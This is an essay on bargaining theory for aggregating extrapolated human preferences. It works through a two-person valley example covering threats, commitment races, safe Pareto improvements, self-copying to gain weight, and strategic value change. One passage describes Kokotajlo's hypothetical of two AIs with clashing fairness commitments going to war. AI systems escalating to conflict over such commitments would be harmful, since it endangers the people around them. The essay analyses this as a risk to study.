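Someone who owns nothing can still improve their bargaining position by making the other person worse off if there is no deal. In 1953, Nash extended his bargaining theory to parties who choose the fallback outcome in this way. Each party announces a threat that they must carry out if the talks fail, and the threats together determine the fallback used in the Nash solution.

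Suppose the empty valley is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben, but Ben can threaten to poison it if they don't agree. A poisoned valley would be worth −10 to Ana and still 0 to Ben. Ana can threaten to dam a river that Ben uses, which would lower his utility by 5 and leave hers unchanged. The table gives Ana's utility, then Ben's, under the Nash solution with lotteries allowed.

| | Ana makes no threat | Ana threatens |
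|---|---|---|
| Ben makes no threat | 6 and 4 | 9 and 1.75 |
| Ben threatens | 3 and 5.2 | 6 and 4 |

Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, they choose the half-and-half plan, as they would have without threats, but both would now fare much worse if the talks broke down.

A threat can benefit the person who makes it even if carrying it out would hurt them. If poisoning the valley would also leave Ben worse off by 1, and Ana makes no threat, the Nash solution gives him 4.7 and her 4.25. The effect is easier to see when parties can pay each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor considers a harm that costs one party nothing to inflict and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. If they split the gain from avoiding it equally, the threatened party pays $500.

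### Refusing to yield

Suppose Ben has bound himself to poison the valley, at a loss of 1 to himself, unless Ana accepts the worse deal. If Ana reasons causally and updates on the threat, she gives in, as with the blackmailer's virus, because accepting gives her 4.25 and refusing gives her −10. If Ben can predict her, a policy of refusing would have prevented the threat and left her with 6.

But an updateless Ana also has to allow for a chance p that he threatens her regardless. Refusing is then worth

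6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p,

which is more than 4.25 if p is below about 11%.

Ben can reason the same way. If his prior makes it likely that Ana gives in to people who always carry out their threats, his best policy may be to become such a person. If she has meanwhile adopted a policy of refusing, she gets −10 and he gets −1.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general danger. In Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it in time, but they crash if both do it simultaneously. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once.

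We can see this in the valley without any poison. Suppose Ana and Ben can each either commit to their favourite plan or wait. If only one commits, the other accepts that plan because it is better than an empty valley. If both wait, they choose the half-and-half plan, and if both commit, the valley stays empty. Let q be the probability Ana assigns to Ben committing. Committing is worth 10(1 − q) to her and waiting is worth 6(1 − q) + q, so she commits if q is below 80%. By the same calculation, Ben commits if the probability he assigns to Ana committing is below two thirds. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to commit, both commit and get 0, though each has followed the policy that looked best from their prior.

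Commitments to fairness can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullying. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. They meet years later and go to war. In the valley, with a fallback of 0, the Nash solution gives Ana 6 and Ben 4, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.3 and 3.8, so Ana and Ben could fight over a very small difference.

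Yudkowsky has suggested a less destructive way to respond to a demand that seems unfair, by accepting it with a probability just low enough that the other party gains nothing by making it. If Ana demands 6.3 and Ben thinks 6 is her fair share, he can accept with a probability slightly below 6/6.3, or about 95%. Ana then expects slightly less than 6, so she has no reason to exaggerate, and they usually still reach a deal. But this doesn't help if one of them has already made a cruder commitment.

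### Learning weakens a bargainer

A researcher who has worked on updateless reasoning argues that very capable AIs are unlikely to avoid these problems by being updateless, though some people expect them to, because they must trade off learning against bargaining strength. If, before deciding, Ana checks whether Ben has committed, she avoids the outcome in which both get 0. But if Ben foresees this, he commits to the city and she gets 1. If she commits without checking, she might get 10 or 0.

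Ana can't avoid Ben's influence by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned about him, he can still influence it, and if it doesn't, she has gained nothing by learning it. Even thinking about what Ben is likely to do can have the same effect as checking. The researcher concludes that agents have to judge, for each kind of information, whether to let it affect their choices. Since their priors differ, they probably won't all make the same judgments.

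Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. He is right that once Ana has a good policy, she can safely look at what Ben did. But she still has to choose that policy using her prior, and in the example, choosing this way led both Ana and Ben to commit.

None of these writers considers an aggregator that already knows everyone's volition. It could choose a plan for Ana and Ben without letting them make commitments against each other, or it could calculate their bargain from a fallback that excludes threats. Either approach would stop threats between the extrapolated people, but before the aggregator exists, present people could still threaten to obstruct the project. Rival groups could also build separate aggregators that have to bargain with one another.

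### Bargains that resist threats

Diffractor traces the $500 payment to an assumption that more options can't make a party worse off. The game of Chicken shows why one might reject this assumption. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If someone then installs a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

Diffractor's remedy is a fallback in which each party's action is the best response to the other's if the talks have really failed. Ben would not give up 1 to poison the valley after the talks had failed, so his threat would no longer count. But there may be several such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose between them. A commenter adds that updateless reasoning might support the original threat, because a person can choose what they would do after a breakdown as part of their overall policy. The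 remedy also gives Ben a reason to change his values so that he enjoys poisoning the valley, since his threat would then count again.

A later proposal for two parties who can pay each other, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), averages over who moves first. The first mover chooses an action and offers the other party just enough to cooperate. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan, gives the first mover as much as they could have extracted, and keeps the rest. A button that destroys $1,000 of Ana's wealth whatever she does is useless to Ben, because it reduces the total available by as much as it reduces what she would get by refusing to cooperate.

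Ben can still gain from threats that depend on what Ana does. Suppose she can choose Y, worth $100 to her and nothing to Ben, or Z, worth $90 to her and $10 to him. If Ben can't affect the result, she keeps $100. If he can destroy everything she would get from Y, the ROSE value gives him $5, half of the $10 he would get if she gave in and chose Z. He would still get only $5 if he could do a thousand times as much damage.

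The valley involves no payments, so we need a version for ordinary bargains. That version selects a plan or lottery that has the highest weighted sum of utilities under some weights and leaves both people equally far from their best acceptable plans, measured with the same weights. The half-and-half plan qualifies if Ben's utility counts double. It then has the highest total, and the shortfalls from their best plans, 4 for Ana and 2 for Ben, are equal. Ben's threat to poison the valley doesn't change the result, because it doesn't affect anyone's best acceptable plan.

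But two lotteries also qualify. One is worth about 6.7 to Ana and 3.5 to Ben, and the other 5.5 to Ana and 4.2 to Ben. All three options are at least as good for both Ana and Ben as a coin toss between forest and city, but they would still have to agree on one.

### Making failure less costly

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage when bargaining fails, without anyone having to decide which bargain is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the parties' strategies that never leaves anyone worse off, whatever strategies they started with, and sometimes leaves someone better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. They would keep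 their relative power but avoid the destruction.

If people have to agree on which improvement to use, they may fail at that too. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe strategies that each party has a reason to adopt separately. If everyone adopts them, everyone gets at least as much as under the Pareto optimal outcome they like least. In the valley, that outcome is the city for Ana and the forest for Ben, so each is sure of at least 1, even if both have committed to their favourite plan. This is better than 0, but far less than the half-and-half plan would give them.

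The guarantee requires that the parties commit independently, can verify each other's commitments, and know what the others want and could do. No party can believe that adopting such a strategy will make the others bargain more aggressively. Each party must also either regard its own commitment as almost no evidence about the others' commitments or ignore that evidence, as a causal decision theorist would. Updateless people who expect others to reason as they do may not meet this last condition.

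A guarantee can also encourage people to demand more. Without one, Ana had a reason to wait if she thought Ben was more than 80% likely to commit. If the guarantee gives her 1 when both commit, committing is worth 10(1 − q) + q to her and waiting is worth 6(1 − q) + q, where q is the probability she assigns to Ben committing. Committing is now better unless she is certain that Ben will commit, in which case the two are equal. Ben would therefore have reason to refuse the guarantee unless Ana could show that it had not raised her demands.

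### Copies and deaths

People might also gain a larger share of the weight by changing who is counted. In a short story posted online in 2010, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that an AI will extrapolate humanity's volition in a week, giving everyone equal weight. He can scan his brain but has storage for only a few hundred copies. Identical copies compress to very little space, so he makes a trillion of them and gives each a unique experience to make it count as a separate person. The rest of humanity ends up with less than 1% of the weight.

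Far fewer copies are enough to change the result in the valley. With two copies of Ben added to the original, the sum of everyone's utilities is 13 for the forest, 18 for the compromise and 19 for the city. The Nash product changes more slowly, giving three Bens a 40% chance of the city and a 60% chance of the compromise. Copies don't affect maximin, because the utility of the worst-off person is the same however many others share it.

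Extrapolation might make Dr. Evil kinder, or make him regret the trick, but one participant in the discussion of the story thought it safer to assume that he would still be evil after reflection. Others suggested counting very similar minds as one. But this would reduce the influence of ordinary majorities whose members resemble one another, and a fringe party could have almost as much say as a large one. Extrapolating all possible humans instead of actual ones would make copying pointless, but someone would have to define "human". If the definition were based on the average of existing people, Dr. Evil could shift it by making copies.

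Another participant suggested that the AI should commit in advance to destroying the copies of anyone who copies themselves a trillion times, so that nobody who understood the AI would try it. Someone asked by what standard this would be an improvement if the AI's utility function gave Dr. Evil 99% of the weight.

The valley shows why that matters for an updateless aggregator. If it ignores copies, Ben has no reason to make any, so there is one Ben and a forest, with a total utility of 11. If it counts them, there are three Bens and a city, with a total of 19. An aggregator whose goal is to maximize the total for everyone who ends up existing should count the copies. One whose goal covers only the original Ana and Ben should ignore them, because the forest gives those two a total of 11 and the city gives them 7. Being updateless lets the aggregator deter copying, but only if its goal already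 excludes the copies.

The result also depends on where the utility scales put zero, which didn't affect how weighted sums ranked the plans while the population was fixed. Subtracting 10 from all of Ben's utilities leaves his preferences among the plans unchanged, but each extra Ben now lowers the total. An aggregator that counts everyone should then ignore copies too.

Killing is another way to change the population. In the 2013 discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant compares this to democracy, which also gives people a reason to kill opponents. Killing voters is not a practical way to win control of the United States today, but one country might launch a nuclear attack on another just before the AI counts everyone. Another participant suggests giving less weight to people who kill or have children to influence the result, but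 doesn't know how to define this precisely.

The simpler remedy is to keep Mennen's assumption of a fixed population and also fix everyone's weights at an early date. Ben then gains nothing by copying himself, or by killing Ana, whose volition would still count. This resembles choosing from a prior, because later events no longer affect the weights. The date has to be in the past, since announcing a future one would give people time to act before it.

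But any date chosen for counting the population favours some groups over others. A participant in the Dr. Evil discussion asked why it would be fair to use the population of 2000, which favours groups that grew during the previous century, instead of the population of 1900. Dr. Evil's descendants would also benefit from growing in number, as earlier groups did. Updateless people have the same difficulty deciding how far back their prior should go.

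### Values changed on purpose

A fixed list doesn't stop the people on it from changing what they want. One participant in the 2013 discussion imagines someone who secretly alters their own mind before the AI starts, so that they will have enormously strong desires if the AI turns out to reward them. The builders would discover this only when the AI surveyed everyone's preferences. A reply suggests keeping everyone's utilities within fixed bounds.

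Bounds work well against a person who claims to want everything ten times as much, because a zero-to-one scale removes the multiplication. Ben would have to change his actual preferences, for example by becoming harder to please. Suppose he trains himself to value the city at 6, the half-and-half plan at only 1 and the forest at −4, so that he would rather leave the valley empty than have the forest.

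On zero-to-one scales, this does not change the outcome, because the half-and-half plan's score only falls from about 1.16 to about 1.06, while the forest and the city still score 1 each. If Ben went further and valued the half-and-half plan no more than the forest, the best he could achieve would be a tie between the forest and the city. By his original values, a coin toss between them is worth 3.5, less than the 4 he would have had without changing.

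The Nash product doesn't depend on the size of Ben's units, but he can still gain under it by becoming harder to please. With the empty valley as the fallback, his new preferences lead to an even chance of the city or the compromise. By his original values, that lottery is worth 5 instead of 4, while Ana's utility falls from 6 to 3.5.

But zero-to-one scales favour people who care about a single yes-or-no question, so someone might narrow their concerns on purpose. Suppose the aggregator faces ten unrelated yes-or-no decisions, and everyone cares equally about each, so each is worth 0.1 on everyone's scale. For a person who learns to care about only one of them, that decision is worth 1, as much as it is worth to ten other people together. They give up their influence over the other nine decisions, but they lose little if those would have gone their way anyway.

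People might also alter their values to protect themselves from threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Ana might come to care intensely about a worthless painting, so that Ben threatens to burn the painting instead of poisoning the valley. If she is just as likely to give in to the new threat, and it is slightly easier for Ben to carry out, he has no reason to return to the old one. If the talks then fail, the damage is much smaller. But an aggregator that took Ana's new concern at face value might protect the painting and sacrifice something she had originally wanted more.

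An updateless aggregator could discourage people from changing their values strategically by using the values they had before they could profit from the change. Ben would then gain nothing by becoming harder to please. But people also change their values for good reasons, and CEV is supposed to include how they would grow. The aggregator would need to distinguish growth from strategic change, which could be difficult because Ben's altered self may sincerely believe he has grown.
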